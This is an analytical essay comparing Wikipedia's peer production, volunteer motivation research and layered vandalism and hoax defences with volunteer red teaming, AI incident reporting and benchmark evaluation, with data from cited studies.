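# Volunteer peer production as a model for evaluating and overseeing AI

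## What peer production is and what AI evaluation demands

In peer production, many people choose their own tasks and contribute to a shared, openly available product, without being directed by an employer or paid a market price. Wikipedia is the best-known case, and the Linux operating system is another. AI evaluation means testing AI models to learn what they can do, how they fail and what harm they might cause. The companies and groups that build and release the models do much of this testing themselves or choose who does it. Open communities might do some of it instead, since Wikipedia's contributors have checked each other's work in public for twenty-five years. Whether their methods would work for AI evaluation depends on why those methods have worked for Wikipedia and on what an AI evaluator has to deliver.

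### Benkler's three conditions

The theory comes from the law professor Yochai Benkler. In *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*, Benkler (2002) sought to explain why programmers were writing excellent free software when, for the most part, no boss had told them to and no customer was paying. Markets direct people through prices, and firms direct them through managers. Both require somebody to specify the job and the worker's abilities in advance, which loses much information because people know more about their own skills and interests than any contract can record. In peer production, people pick their own tasks. Some overrate themselves and pick badly, which is why, Benkler observed, practically every successful project has some form of peer review or statistical weeding-out.

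Benkler named three conditions under which peer production works. The task must be modular, meaning that it divides into pieces people can produce separately and at different times. The pieces must be mostly small, so that people with little time or enthusiasm can finish one, and should preferably vary in size, so that more motivated people can take on more. Integration, which includes checking the pieces and fitting them together, must take little effort. One of Benkler's examples that met all three conditions was a project in which tens of thousands of people mapped craters on Mars in five-minute stints, doing work that would normally go to full-time scientists with doctorates. Peer-produced novels mostly fail because readers expect a novel to be coherent. When integration takes a lot of effort, either the project fails or the integrator has to claim the value of the result, and contributors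 who expect that lose their reason to join.

Benkler built this theory largely from projects that had already succeeded, so it is better at explaining what success requires than at predicting which new projects will succeed. He did not predict that peer production would replace firms or markets.

Peer production does not have to be unpaid. Benkler's most important example was academic science, where researchers earn salaries but choose their own problems. In *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, Williams (2026) restates the theory for scientists and likewise treats volunteering as common but optional, while every successful case has an integration step. The distinction between peer production and volunteering matters in AI because many contributors to open projects receive prizes, authorship or a university salary.

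### Wikipedia's working parts

Wikipedia's unit of work is the edit, a single change to a page, and anyone who makes one is an editor. The Citizens and Technology Lab's *Discovering our Collective Potential with the Science of Wikipedia* (2026) describes one editor's career, which illustrates most of the other parts of how Wikipedia works. At twelve, Valentyn Nefedov walked around his Ukrainian village of 235 people, counted its garden societies and added the total, 42, to the village's page. The sentence had no citation and was eventually removed.

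Editors usually remove material by reverting, which undoes an edit by restoring the earlier version of the page. They can do this because each page has a public edit history, which lists each change, when it was made and which account made it. Anyone can compare two versions to see what changed. A bad edit is therefore easy to repair, and the repair is also public.

Every article also has a talk page, where editors argue about what the article should contain. In 2023 Ukrainian editors disagreed over whether to call the former president Petro Poroshenko an oligarch. Nefedov proposed presenting the views of the media, scholars and Poroshenko himself side by side with opinion poll results, and the article has kept that structure.

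Nefedov had by then become one of the community's leaders. Administrators are volunteers whom the community trusts to block users, delete pages and limit who can edit them. According to the Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group at Cornell University, they also write software to counter vandalism and break bad news gently, for instance to people whose memorial pages for dead relatives must be deleted.

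Wikipedia fits Benkler's conditions for peer production closely. An edit can be as small as a comma or as large as a whole article, editors don't have to wait for each other, and reverting an edit takes seconds.

### Three jobs in AI

Red teaming means trying to make an AI system misbehave to find its weaknesses. The work splits easily, since one person can probe one model in one conversation without waiting for anybody else. The tasks also vary in size. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 published exercises and methods and found engagements lasting from thirty minutes to two weeks, with participants ranging from lay people to licensed professionals and security practitioners. Some exercises are open to the public, such as those at the hacker convention DEF CON, and others are work for hire. Software now does a large part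 of the attacking, with 190 of the 228 cases describing automated methods and 38 describing manual ones. However, these figures count publications, so they are weak evidence of how much manual testing companies do internally.

Checking red teamers' results is harder than dividing up their work. Most Wikipedia editors can agree on a spelling mistake, but judging whether a chatbot's answer about medication is a failure requires a definition of harm. Feffer and colleagues found that some exercises never gave their participants one. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) likewise describes a field without agreement on scope, structure or assessment criteria.

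Incident documentation starts after release. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Documenting one means gathering reports, working out what happened and classifying the case. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that regulations and standards formally give developers and deploying companies the main responsibility for monitoring. Yet *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) credits voluntary initiatives with most of the reporting effort. People also notice things that automatic monitors miss. In one study that Sidhu and colleagues cite, humans reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI cloud services.

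The boundaries of an incident are unclear, even though it seems like a natural module. Nobody has settled when one incident ends and the next begins, or whether the same failure in a thousand deployments counts once or a thousand times. Some definitions include near misses while others require actual harm, so totals vary. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives 1,460 incidents for the AI Incident Database, a public collection. For the news-based monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, it gives 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, drawn from clusters of articles.

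Model evaluation, in the narrower sense used here, means measuring models against a common standard, usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmark results often feed a public ranking called a leaderboard, though some leaderboards rank models by people's votes instead. Writing benchmark questions is almost ideally suited to peer production, since a nurse can write one about drug doses and a Kiswahili speaker can translate it. Running the benchmark is less well suited because it requires computing power, access to the model and one agreed procedure.

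A 2025 exercise by the international network of AI safety institutes, which are government testing bodies, shows the difference. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found that Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data, and that its staff are listed as co-authors of the report. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no document shows that Kenya ran a model.

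Developers largely decide what gets assessed, who tests, who pays and what the public learns, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues work for evaluation organisations and so have a stake in the demand for outside testing, but *Frontier AI Auditing* gave a similar account in January 2026. It described most outside evaluators as having only the access of ordinary users and depending on companies' goodwill. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised some independent evaluators employee-like access, which is a real change for the few organisations that receive it but does not help individual volunteers.

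### What oversight adds, and four tests

Oversight needs somebody who can act on the findings of an evaluation, and this is where the comparison with Wikipedia is weakest. A Wikipedia editor who finds an error can usually correct it immediately, but a tester who finds a flaw in a company's model cannot retrain the model, restrict it or take it off the market. If the model's weights are public, the tester can alter one copy, but everyone else's copies stay the same.

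Findings therefore have to be shared, usually through a flaw report, which documents, with evidence, conditions or behaviour that allow an AI system to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Unlike an incident, a flaw need not have hurt anyone yet. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve reporting systems and found forms with between 7 and 53 fields. Recipients do not pass reports on by default, so a person who discovers a flaw common to several companies' models has to notify each company separately.

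An evaluator's concern may reach the developer and still go unresolved. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) set out where it might go next: to a senior employee responsible for safety, to the company's board, to a government body, or nowhere. New American state laws also differ on whether developers must undergo outside evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues report that California will certify independent verification organisations but does not oblige any developer to use one, whereas Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced models to undergo yearly outside audits from 2028.

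Four tests of credibility apply to every project in the sections below: whether its findings are accurate, whether they cover what matters, whether they are independent of the developer, and whether anyone acts on them.

Accuracy means that the reported behaviour happened as described and that a second competent person would judge it the same way. Reports go out of date faster than encyclopedia articles, because a result for one version of a model may not hold for the next. Coverage means how much of a model's behaviour people have examined. A thousand accurate reports about English-language chat do not show how a model behaves in Kiswahili or in a hospital.

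Adan and colleagues define independence strictly. Evaluators must be able to choose their methods, interpret their results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to continue evaluating over time. In twelve African evaluation projects, evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure never reached more than partial independence. This result follows partly from the definition, but it is still a useful warning for volunteers, who may write every question in a benchmark and yet rely on a company's free credits to run it.

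Meeting one test can make it harder to meet another. A developer's internal team may do best on accuracy and action because it has the logs and the authority to change the model, but it fails on independence because it works for the developer. A public incident database has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It can be entirely independent without anyone having a duty to read it.

### Best effort, total effort, weakest effort

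More people won't necessarily do a job better just because it can be divided into pieces. The economist Jack Hirshleifer sorted public goods, which benefit everybody whether or not they contributed, by how individual efforts combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies this to computer systems, using a city's defences as an illustration. The sum of efforts counts if the wall's strength depends on all the builders' work together, the weakest effort counts if attackers come over at the lowest point, and the best single effort counts if there are several walls and only the highest matters.

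In the model, person *i* puts in effort *xᵢ* at a cost of *cᵢ* per unit and gains *vᵢ* if the system works. The system works with probability *P(F)*, where *F* is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the efforts. Each person therefore maximises

*P(F)·vᵢ − cᵢ·xᵢ*

When the result depends on everyone's total effort or on the single best effort, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free ride. When it depends on the lowest effort, any effort above that level is wasted, so the person with the lowest ratio sets the level for everyone.

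Suppose that people benefit equally but some find the work harder than others. A larger group is more likely to include someone who finds it easy, which raises reliability when reliability depends on the sum of everyone's effort. But it is also more likely to include someone who finds it hard, which lowers reliability when reliability depends on whoever makes the least effort. Adding identical members changes neither outcome. More people therefore help only by adding variety, which is close to Benkler's argument about self-selection. In the model, though, one person does everything, which is nothing like Wikipedia. Varian assumes that people care only about the result and the effort it takes, and Wikipedia's editors evidently have other reasons to contribute.

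Neither economist was writing about AI evaluation, and the application in the table is this text's own.

| Task | Effort that decides the outcome | What additional people bring |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one flaw in a model | The best single effort | A better chance that somebody has the right knowledge or idea |
| Covering a model's many uses | The sum of efforts | More languages, trades and situations, if people do not all test the same thing |
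| Keeping a dangerous finding secret until the developer has fixed it | The weakest effort | More chances of a leak |

A single red-teaming exercise can involve all three. Opening it to thousands of people improves the search and the coverage, but it also makes it harder to contain a discovery such as how to extract instructions for a weapon. Wikipedia seldom faces this problem, because its editors work from published sources.

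### Benchmarks as a commons

Benchmarks also need upkeep. Any number of people can use one without using it up, but if models train on its questions, their scores stop measuring ability, and somebody has to notice and replace the questions. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) therefore counts benchmarks and leaderboards, along with data, computing power, models and energy, among the shared resources that a community has to govern if they are to last. Its taxonomy crosses these five resource layers with eight design principles from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations.

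Ostrom found that lasting communities tend to have clear boundaries, rules that suit local conditions and match what members take to what they give, monitors who answer to the members, and penalties that grow with the offence. Their members tend to have a say in changing the rules, easy ways to settle disputes, and freedom to organise themselves without interference from outside authorities. Large systems also tend to have smaller groups nested within bigger ones.

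Garrido-Merchán's taxonomy classifies existing arrangements by these principles but does not test whether benchmarks that follow them survive longer. Garrido-Merchán rates the evaluation layer strong on voluntary contribution and nested organisation but weak on penalties, because contributors can do little to free riders except exclude them. Well-resourced organisations capture a disproportionate share of a popular benchmark's value.

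## Why people contribute without pay, and why they leave

*Countering Underproduction of Peer Produced Goods* (2025) lists reasons that earlier researchers found for contributing to peer production, including enjoyment, learning, returning a favour, professional duty and the hope of a better reputation. Some people contribute for a class assignment or as part of their job. Most of the motives are intrinsic, meaning that people value the activity for its own sake. Valentyn Nefedov, the Ukrainian administrator, told the Citizens and Technology Lab that his pride came from the community, where people trusted him with questions, he could mentor younger editors, and he had met people around the world who care about free knowledge.

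People are not always right about their own motives, though, so edit histories and experiments are better evidence than interviews.

### The core and the crowd

Around 2011, about 300,000 people edited Wikipedia in a typical month, and about 5,000 of them made more than 100 edits. This small core does a large share of the work, but it can't know everything. For example, a core editor was unlikely to walk around Nefedov's village and count its garden societies. Power is also uneven, and Shaw and Hill's *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* describes entrenched leaders and deep inequalities in many peer production projects.

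In *Wikipedians Are Born, Not Made*, Panciera, Halfaker and Terveen (2009) found that heavy editors did significantly more work than other editors from their first day. This suggests that they arrive as heavy contributors rather than becoming so gradually as the community draws them in. They started intensely, slowed down a little and then stayed fairly busy. Their edits also lasted longer, and they cited the community's norms more often to justify them.

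The title overstates the evidence. Heavy editors can only be identified in hindsight, so someone who started just as intensely but quit after a hostile reception would not be counted as one. Early activity may show who could stay, but how the community treats those people still affects whether they do. Panciera and colleagues suggested tailoring the first experience of editing to keep more newcomers.

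### Experiments with awards and thanks

Wikipedia editors can give each other barnstars, small digital medals posted on the recipient's page. Productive editors attract more barnstars anyway, so comparing editors with and without them reveals little about whether the medals affect productivity. In *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, Restivo and van de Rijt (2012) therefore gave them out at random. They listed the 144,120 people who had edited English Wikipedia in the previous 30 days, kept the most productive 1%, and removed anyone who already had a barnstar or held special powers. They then drew 200 people from the rest, gave 100 a barnstar, and followed all 200 for 90 days.

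Relative to their own output in the month before, editors who received the barnstar award had a median productivity 60% higher than those who did not. Both groups slowed down, partly because the sample consisted of editors who had been unusually busy. The 60% figure fits the published medians only if the medians include the month before the award. In that case, recipients kept up about 65% of their earlier monthly pace and the others about 40%, so the award only slowed a decline. Nineteen of the 200 editors stopped editing altogether, and five of them had received the award.

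These people had a long record of editing. Restivo and van de Rijt (2014), in *No praise without effort*, later warned that rewards might backfire with people who were not yet part of the core community. Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, instead tested newcomers to the German-language Wikipedia. Gallus and respected editors set up a new award called the Edelweiss with Star. About 3,000 people made their first article edit each month. Software picked out those who had edited at least twice over five days or more, and a manual check removed vandals, advertisers and secondary accounts. Of the roughly 370 people left, 150 drawn at random got the award. The comparison included 4,007 people over eleven monthly rounds.

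| Period after the award | Still active, with award | Still active, without award |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 42% | 35% |
| First quarter | 52% | 47% |
| Second quarter | 34% | 31% |
| Third quarter | 27% | 24% |
| Fourth quarter | 26% | 23% |
| Fifth quarter | 21% | 20% |

The difference was statistically significant until the fourth quarter. The first-month difference was smaller when counting only edits to articles (36% against 32%). Award winners were also more likely to join discussions on talk pages (19% against 13%), which fits the idea that the award made them feel like members. But they may also have enjoyed the status, or knowing that somebody was looking at their work, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Some winners received a second or third award in the first two quarters. Gallus did not assign these later awards at random, and they may have prolonged the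 effect.

This is a good result for an award that is only a picture of a flower. Still, about three-quarters of the winners made no edits in the fourth quarter. The screening had also left only about one newcomer in eight in the experiment, so the results don't show how the award would affect people who edit once and never come back.

A simple thank-you may work as well. The Citizens and Technology Lab organised hundreds of volunteers to thank more than 2,700 new and experienced editors in four languages. In preliminary results, the editors they thanked stayed active for longer, spent more time editing, and sent 61% more thanks to others.

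### How Wikipedia drove newcomers away

Most newcomers have had a much colder reception. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) traced how this happened on English Wikipedia. The number of active editors (people who make at least five edits a month) grew from hundreds in 2001 to 56,400 in March 2007, then began to fall. By March 2026 English Wikipedia had more than seven million articles but, according to the Citizens and Technology Lab, had not kept as many editors as it had in its early years.

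Wikipedia's growth had brought vandals. *Wikipedia and the End of Open Collaboration?* (Hill and Shaw, 2020) estimates that damaging edits rose from 5% of all edits in 2001–2004 to around 30% in 2007, or between 20,000 and 40,000 a day. One hoax biography suggested that the journalist John Seigenthaler had been involved in Robert Kennedy's assassination. The community responded by tightening its rules about living people and building software to reject bad edits faster. In 2006 Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, urged editors to put quality before quantity.

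A decline in the quality of newcomers does not seem to fully explain why editors rejected more of them. Two researchers and three Wikipedia editors judged 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, without seeing the dates. The share acting in good faith fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006 and then stayed fairly steady. Between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, the share of good-faith newcomers who had an edit reverted in their first session tripled, from 6.1% to 18.2%, and the share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%. That second share did not recover.

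Automation also made rejection less personal. By mid-2008, three-quarters of new users received their first message from an automated tool. By custom, a Wikipedia editor who reverts someone's edit should discuss it if asked. In 2010, editors who had reverted a newcomer by hand replied 56% of the time, compared with 7% for users of Huggle, a program for judging edits as fast as possible.

Newcomers who stayed found Wikipedia's rules harder to change. The community accepted 27 of 217 proposed policies and guidelines in 2005 and 24 of 348 in 2006, and by 2011 people were making only 16 proposals a year. Editors also became more likely to revert changes to existing rules, especially those by newer editors. More people wrote non-binding essays about how Wikipedia should work.

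Halfaker and colleagues conclude that rejection caused the decline "at least in part", and their caution is justified. The share of good-faith newcomers with a reverted edit rose by 12 percentage points. Even if all of those additional newcomers left, and a quarter of them would have stayed without the revert, survival would have fallen by only about three points, but it fell by fourteen. Deleted articles, warning messages and later rejections may account for some of the rest, but first-session reverts alone almost certainly can't. The evidence that automated reverts harm good-faith newcomers more than other reverts do is also thin, because the estimate is imprecise and only just statistically significant.

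The general pattern has held up well elsewhere. In *Revisiting "The Rise and Decline" in a Population of Peer Production Projects*, TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill (2018) repeated most of the analysis on 740 wikis (websites that their users write together) hosted by Wikia, now called Fandom. The average wiki grew and then declined, newcomers whose edits were rejected were less likely to stay, and rules became harder to change as the wikis aged. Because the wikis peaked in different years, the rise of Facebook is unlikely to explain the pattern. The researchers could not test the effect of automated tools, which were rare on Wikia, and they did not separate good-faith newcomers from vandals. In the Community Data Science Collective's *Revisiting the 'Rise and Decline'* (2018), they admit that no existing work, including their own, explains these life cycles satisfactorily.

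Benjamin Mako Hill, a communication professor who co-wrote the replication, used to oppose almost any limit on contributions but now thinks that communities have to trade off blocking bad content against losing good content. Communities can see the bad content they block, but not the good content they lose. *The Challenge of Peer-Produced Websites* (Joseph, 2025) reports Hill's analysis of a fan site whose new defences stopped more than 70% of the bad content but also reduced good content by 20 to 40%. Nobody in the community had noticed the reduction in good content. An AI incident database that lengthens its submission form runs the same risk, because people who give up halfway leave no report.

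### The encyclopedias that failed

The 740 wikis were among the largest on Wikia, so even the replication covers only successful projects. Most projects never grow enough to decline. According to Hill and Shaw, for every wiki that attracts several contributors, many others never attract a second contributor. They give no count, so the failure rate is unclear, but anyone who reasons from Wikipedia alone will be too optimistic about a new project.

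Before Wikipedia, seven projects had tried to build a collaborative online encyclopedia in English. In *Almost Wikipedia*, Hill (2013) compared all eight projects using 11 interviews with their initiators and about 3,000 pages of archives. Several of the earlier projects built lasting communities, but none came close to Wikipedia's size. Hill suggests that Wikipedia drew more people because it offered a familiar product, was easy to contribute to, and gave individuals little ownership of the text.

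Familiarity mattered because people who know what an encyclopedia looks like need little instruction. Some of the other founders wanted to invent a new kind of reference work, and many concentrated on software. Nieman Lab's *The contribution conundrum* (2011) reports that one told Hill "content was the community's job. But there was no community." Nupedia, which Wales and Larry Sanger ran before Wikipedia, had experts vet its articles and shut down with about two dozen. Low ownership helped because nobody had to write something worthy of their name, and a stranger could fix a sentence without intruding on somebody's article.

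With one big success and seven smaller projects, Hill can offer plausible explanations but can't test them properly. If those explanations are right, AI evaluation starts at a disadvantage. Few people have seen a flaw report or know what a good one looks like. AI projects also often attract people with authorship, prizes or a place in a ranking, whereas Wikipedia's editors have little ownership of the articles. Such rewards may bring in experts but put off people who have only a small correction to offer. Barnstars avoid this problem because they honour editors without giving them any claim to the article.

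### What attracts people to AI evaluation

Evidence about AI volunteers is much thinner. In *Editor's Story* (Atherton, Lam and colleagues, 2023), the AI Incident Database profiled four of its editors, two volunteers and two staff. Their accounts suggest that professional interest and learning matter most. Daniel Atherton, a volunteer, was already cataloguing AI incidents for other work. Kate Perkins, also a volunteer, worked on responsible AI, read about the database in a magazine and immediately began submitting reports. Khoa Lam made an interactive timeline of the incidents to understand them and later applied for a staff job.

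Perkins submitted reports for seventeen months before becoming an editor, and half of the active editors had earned their positions by submitting many good reports. The website also ranks submitters. So the database offers some of the status that Wikipedia does, and interest in it can lead to paid work. But the profiles were part of a recruitment drive and covered four people who had stayed, so they don't show why others left.

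Public red teaming exercises are short, so people can join out of curiosity or for a prize without planning to come back. Turnout at these events is therefore poor evidence that people would test models for years.

Repetitive work may not need volunteers who stay long. Volunteers can do simple AI tests the way they mapped Martian craters, if each test takes a few minutes and somebody keeps recruiting. This works less well for tests that take practice, because the project loses a skilled tester each time somebody gets bored and leaves.

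Volunteers may be harder to keep when the work is disturbing. The four database editors named research puzzles, such as dating an incident or deciding whether it was one, as their biggest challenge, although Lam called some incidents harrowing. But reading a news report about harm is very different from spending evenings getting a chatbot to produce abuse. The closest evidence from Wikipedia concerns insults. One study that the Citizens and Technology Lab cites found that editors lost between half an active day and two active days, on average, after receiving a toxic comment. In another, women editors described avoiding work that might lead to conflict. If disturbing tests have a similar effect, a volunteer project would lose more testers from some groups than from others, leaving it with narrower coverage as well as fewer people. Long-term work of this kind is probably a job for paid staff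 with proper support.

### Free labor for rich companies

The objection to volunteer evaluation is that it gives free labor to some of the world's richest companies, which would otherwise have to pay people to find faults in their models. Hill and Shaw describe earlier firms that borrowed the methods of open communities while keeping control and the money. Airbnb, for example, built a paid marketplace with reputation tools much like those of CouchSurfing, a community that forbade hosts to charge guests. AI companies train their models on Wikipedia, and their answers now appear above it in search results. Joseph quotes Hill as saying that these companies are "kicking the legs out from underneath the table they're eating off of." Wikipedia's readership had begun to fall by 2025, and fewer readers probably means fewer future editors.

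One reply is that consumers benefit as well as companies. The Citizens and Technology Lab cites economists who value English Wikipedia at roughly $42 billion a year to American consumers, and companies' use of it doesn't make it less useful to them. Payment also has drawbacks. Testers paid by a developer are less independent of it, and Gallus notes that small cash rewards are often worse for volunteers' motivation than none.

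This reply is convincing when the results are public, but not when a company keeps volunteers' findings private, because then the company gets the benefit and the public gets almost nothing. By Benkler's reasoning, such a project will also struggle to keep its contributors. A company can reasonably ask testers to wait to publish while it fixes a dangerous flaw, but if it wants to keep the findings private permanently, it should pay for them.

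## How Wikipedia catches errors and vandalism

Wikipedia normally publishes an edit as soon as its author saves it, without anyone's approval. A series of checks, some by software and some by people, then removes most bad edits. Each check misses many of them, but later checks can catch what earlier ones missed, so no single check has to be very reliable.

### One bad edit, layer by layer

When someone replaces a paragraph in a small town's article with insults, edit filters are the first layer to check the change and the only one that acts before publication. Experienced volunteers write the filters as rules that match known kinds of abuse, such as a new account blanking a whole page. If an edit matches, the filter may show a warning or refuse to save the edit, in which case the person can report a mistake. A careless rule could block thousands of people, so few volunteers have permission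 to write filters. *Wichtige Fragen*, a set of research notes on edit filters, lists 155 volunteers with this permission on English Wikipedia and four on the Catalan edition.

If no filter catches the insults, they go live, and a program called ClueBot NG usually checks them within seconds. Volunteers launched it in 2010 and trained it on edits people had labelled as vandalism or not. It scores each new edit, reverts those above a threshold and leaves the editor instructions for reporting an error.

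Edits below the threshold stay up and appear in the feed of recent changes, which volunteers called patrollers review. Other models also score these edits (originally through a service called ORES), so patrollers can choose to see only the ones most likely to be bad. Many patrollers use Huggle or similar programs, and The Verge's *This machine kills trolls* calls these volunteers "cyborgs". The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, named thirteen bots and patrol tools in an account published by the writers' organisation PEN America. Volunteers had built many of them.

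Subtler vandalism, such as changing a small town's founding date by ten years, is harder to catch. The edit contains no insult for a filter to match, and a patroller who has never heard of the town may let it pass. An editor who has the article on their watchlist, a list of pages whose changes they follow, is more likely to know the right date. If nobody is watching the page, the error stays until a reader notices it, which may take a long time because few people read about small towns.

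### Why checking afterwards works

Publishing first looks reckless, but checking everything first is expensive too. Let *p* be the share of edits that do damage, *h* the harm a bad edit does per hour, *t* the hours it stays up and *r* the effort of reverting it. Let *m* be the effort, per edit, of watching the feed. Under the alternative system somebody spends effort *c* approving each edit, and making a good contributor wait costs *w*. Publishing first is cheaper when

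*m + p(ht + r) < c + (1 − p)w*

Insults added to a town's page can be removed with one click and may be visible for only a few seconds, so fixing them afterwards takes little work and limits the harm. Checking edits before they are published takes far more work, because editors must review every edit, good or bad. Waiting for approval can also drive contributors away, since many people will not come back to see whether an editor accepted a small correction. Nupedia, which checked everything before publication, finished very few articles.

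The ease of undoing edits also discourages vandals. Writing an insult takes longer than removing it, so someone who vandalises by hand will usually tire before the patrollers do.

Correcting errors after they appear works less well when the harm is severe or outlasts the edit. A false accusation against a living person can do lasting damage in an hour. People may also copy an error before anyone reverts it. Hoaxers once invented an Aboriginal Australian god called Jar'Edo Wens, who ended up in at least one nonfiction book, where Wikipedia's editors could not remove him. Chatbots have made this worse. According to Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), they pick up new Wikipedia edits so quickly that people now try to manipulate even obscure articles.

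### How strict should the software be?

A program that reverts edits automatically has to balance the vandalism it misses against the good edits it wrongly reverts. If 70 of 1,000 edits are damaging, a filter that catches 40% of the damage and wrongly reverts 0.1% of the 930 good edits would remove 28 bad edits and about one good one. People would have to find the other 42 bad edits.

According to its documentation, ClueBot NG is set to keep false positives at or below 0.1%, and it catches about 40% of vandalism at that setting. Under an older limit of 0.25%, it caught about 55%.

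| Setting | Bad edits removed | Good edits wrongly reverted | Bad edits left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% ceiling | 28 | 0.9 | 42 |
| 0.25% ceiling | 38.5 | 2.3 | 31.5 |

For about every ten additional bad edits it removes, the looser setting wrongly reverts one or two more good ones. On a day with 100,000 edits, it would wrongly revert about 230 good edits, compared with about 90 under the stricter setting. Many of them would be by newcomers, who are quick to leave after a rejection. In the debate over Wikipedia's bot approval request for ClueBot NG (2010), a defender of the program argued that errors were essentially inevitable and that most people accepted the rate of 0.25%. Another participant objected that it was discouraging to feel like "prey to a machine" and then face an arduous appeal. The program later moved to the stricter setting, which suggests that the objection had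 some force.

The figure of 70 bad edits in 1,000 is realistic but uncertain. A commenter on Slashdot's *Competition Produces Vandalism Detection For Wikis* reports that a labelled research collection held 2,391 cases of vandalism among 32,452 edits, or about 7%. Hill and Shaw's estimate for 2007 was about four times as high. The estimates cover different years and probably different kinds of damage. The edit filters that Wikipedia introduced in 2009 also now stop some vandalism before anyone can count it.

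The patrollers' queue can be much less strict than ClueBot NG because a person looks at each edit before reverting it. *New filters for edit review/Quality and Intent Filters*, a help page for MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia, describes a broad filter that finds about 82% of problem edits on English Wikipedia, though only about 15% of the edits it flags are problems. It would find about 34 of the 42 bad edits that ClueBot NG left behind, in a list of roughly 230 edits. Patrollers would then read 230 edits instead of 970, and about eight bad edits would remain for watchers and readers. The number remaining would probably be higher than eight, because the 82% figure includes easy cases that ClueBot NG has already removed.

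### What happened when the bot broke

In the first half of 2011, ClueBot NG, a program that reverts vandalism, went down four times, for days or weeks each time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) used these outages as a natural experiment, comparing how quickly editors and other programs reverted edits with and without it. The time to revert almost doubled during the outages. Reviewers reverted a smaller share of the edits made while ClueBot NG was down, but they eventually reverted the ones it would normally have caught.

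When ClueBot NG failed, people and other tools could do its work, but more slowly. This is good evidence that the layers back each other up, because nobody timed the failures to suit the research. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if all automation failed, since Huggle and other bots kept running. Time to revert also leaves out bad edits that nobody found.

A long outage might have had worse effects. Volunteers run many of these bots in their spare time, and one person's illness or boredom can take a bot offline. Editors keep a list of core bots, whose loss would noticeably disrupt Wikipedia, and ask whether anyone could take over each one if its operator became unavailable.

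### Hoaxes that survive

Hoaxers, unlike vandals who insult people to get attention, want to be believed. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied 21,218 English Wikipedia articles about invented people, events and things, which editors had flagged as hoaxes and then deleted. Trusted editors patrol new articles as well as edits, and they looked at 80% of new articles within an hour and 95% within a day. The times below are measured from when a patroller looked at the article.

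| Time since patrol | Share of hoaxes flagged |
|---|---|
| One hour | 90% |
| One day | 92% |
| One week | 94% |
| One month | 96% |

About 1% of the hoaxes lasted more than a year. Nearly as many were caught within an hour as within a day, so a hoax that got through the first hour was fairly safe. One that had survived a day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting another year. Hoaxes with more readers per day tended to be caught sooner, but the relationship was weak, and 24 hoaxes collected more than 10,000 views each. An article on an imaginary war, the "Bicholim conflict", held Wikipedia's "good article" status for five years.

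These figures make Wikipedia look better at catching hoaxes than it is, because they include only hoaxes that somebody discovered. Kumar and colleagues found more by running their own detection program over Wikipedia's full history, so the true share of long-lived hoaxes is higher than 1% by an unknown amount.

A comparison of successful and failed hoaxes helps explain what patrollers miss. The hoaxes that patrollers caught were almost bare text, with a median of no links to other articles. Successful hoaxes had a median of 11 links, compared with 12 for real articles, and were nearly twice as long. Some genuine articles with poor formatting were wrongly flagged as hoaxes. In an experiment, people saw a hoax beside a real article and had to pick out the hoax without searching the web or following links. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and a program was right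 86% of the time on the same pairs.

The program did better partly because it used the public edit history. Only about 3% of legitimate articles came from accounts less than an hour old, compared with 60% of failed hoaxes and 25% of successful ones. It also checked whether other articles had mentioned the subject before the article existed. A convincing layout is easy to copy, but a real subject has usually left traces on many pages over several years. (Some hoaxers planted mentions elsewhere first, apparently without logging in.)

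### Subtle errors and overall accuracy

False statements inside genuine articles are harder to study than invented articles because editors have no standard way to tag a single false fact. In *Editorial governance under pressure*, Formisano, Hine and colleagues (2026) came closer to studying them by examining edits to American politicians' pages during the 2024 presidential election. They used a model to predict how likely an edit was to be reverted, and classified more than 1,700 edits by hand. The number of edits and their predicted risk of being reverted both rose around major political events, most of all on Republicans' pages, especially Donald Trump's.

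Editors reverted high-risk edits quickly, but problematic edits with lower scores could stay for long periods. Overt misinformation made up only about 1% of the classified edits, and most of those cases involved biased wording more than false facts. The fast response to high-risk edits is partly expected, because the risk scores come from a model that predicts which edits people revert. The slow response to the others is more informative, and it fits the evidence on hoaxes, where reviewers also acted quickly on content that looked wrong but slowly on content that looked normal.

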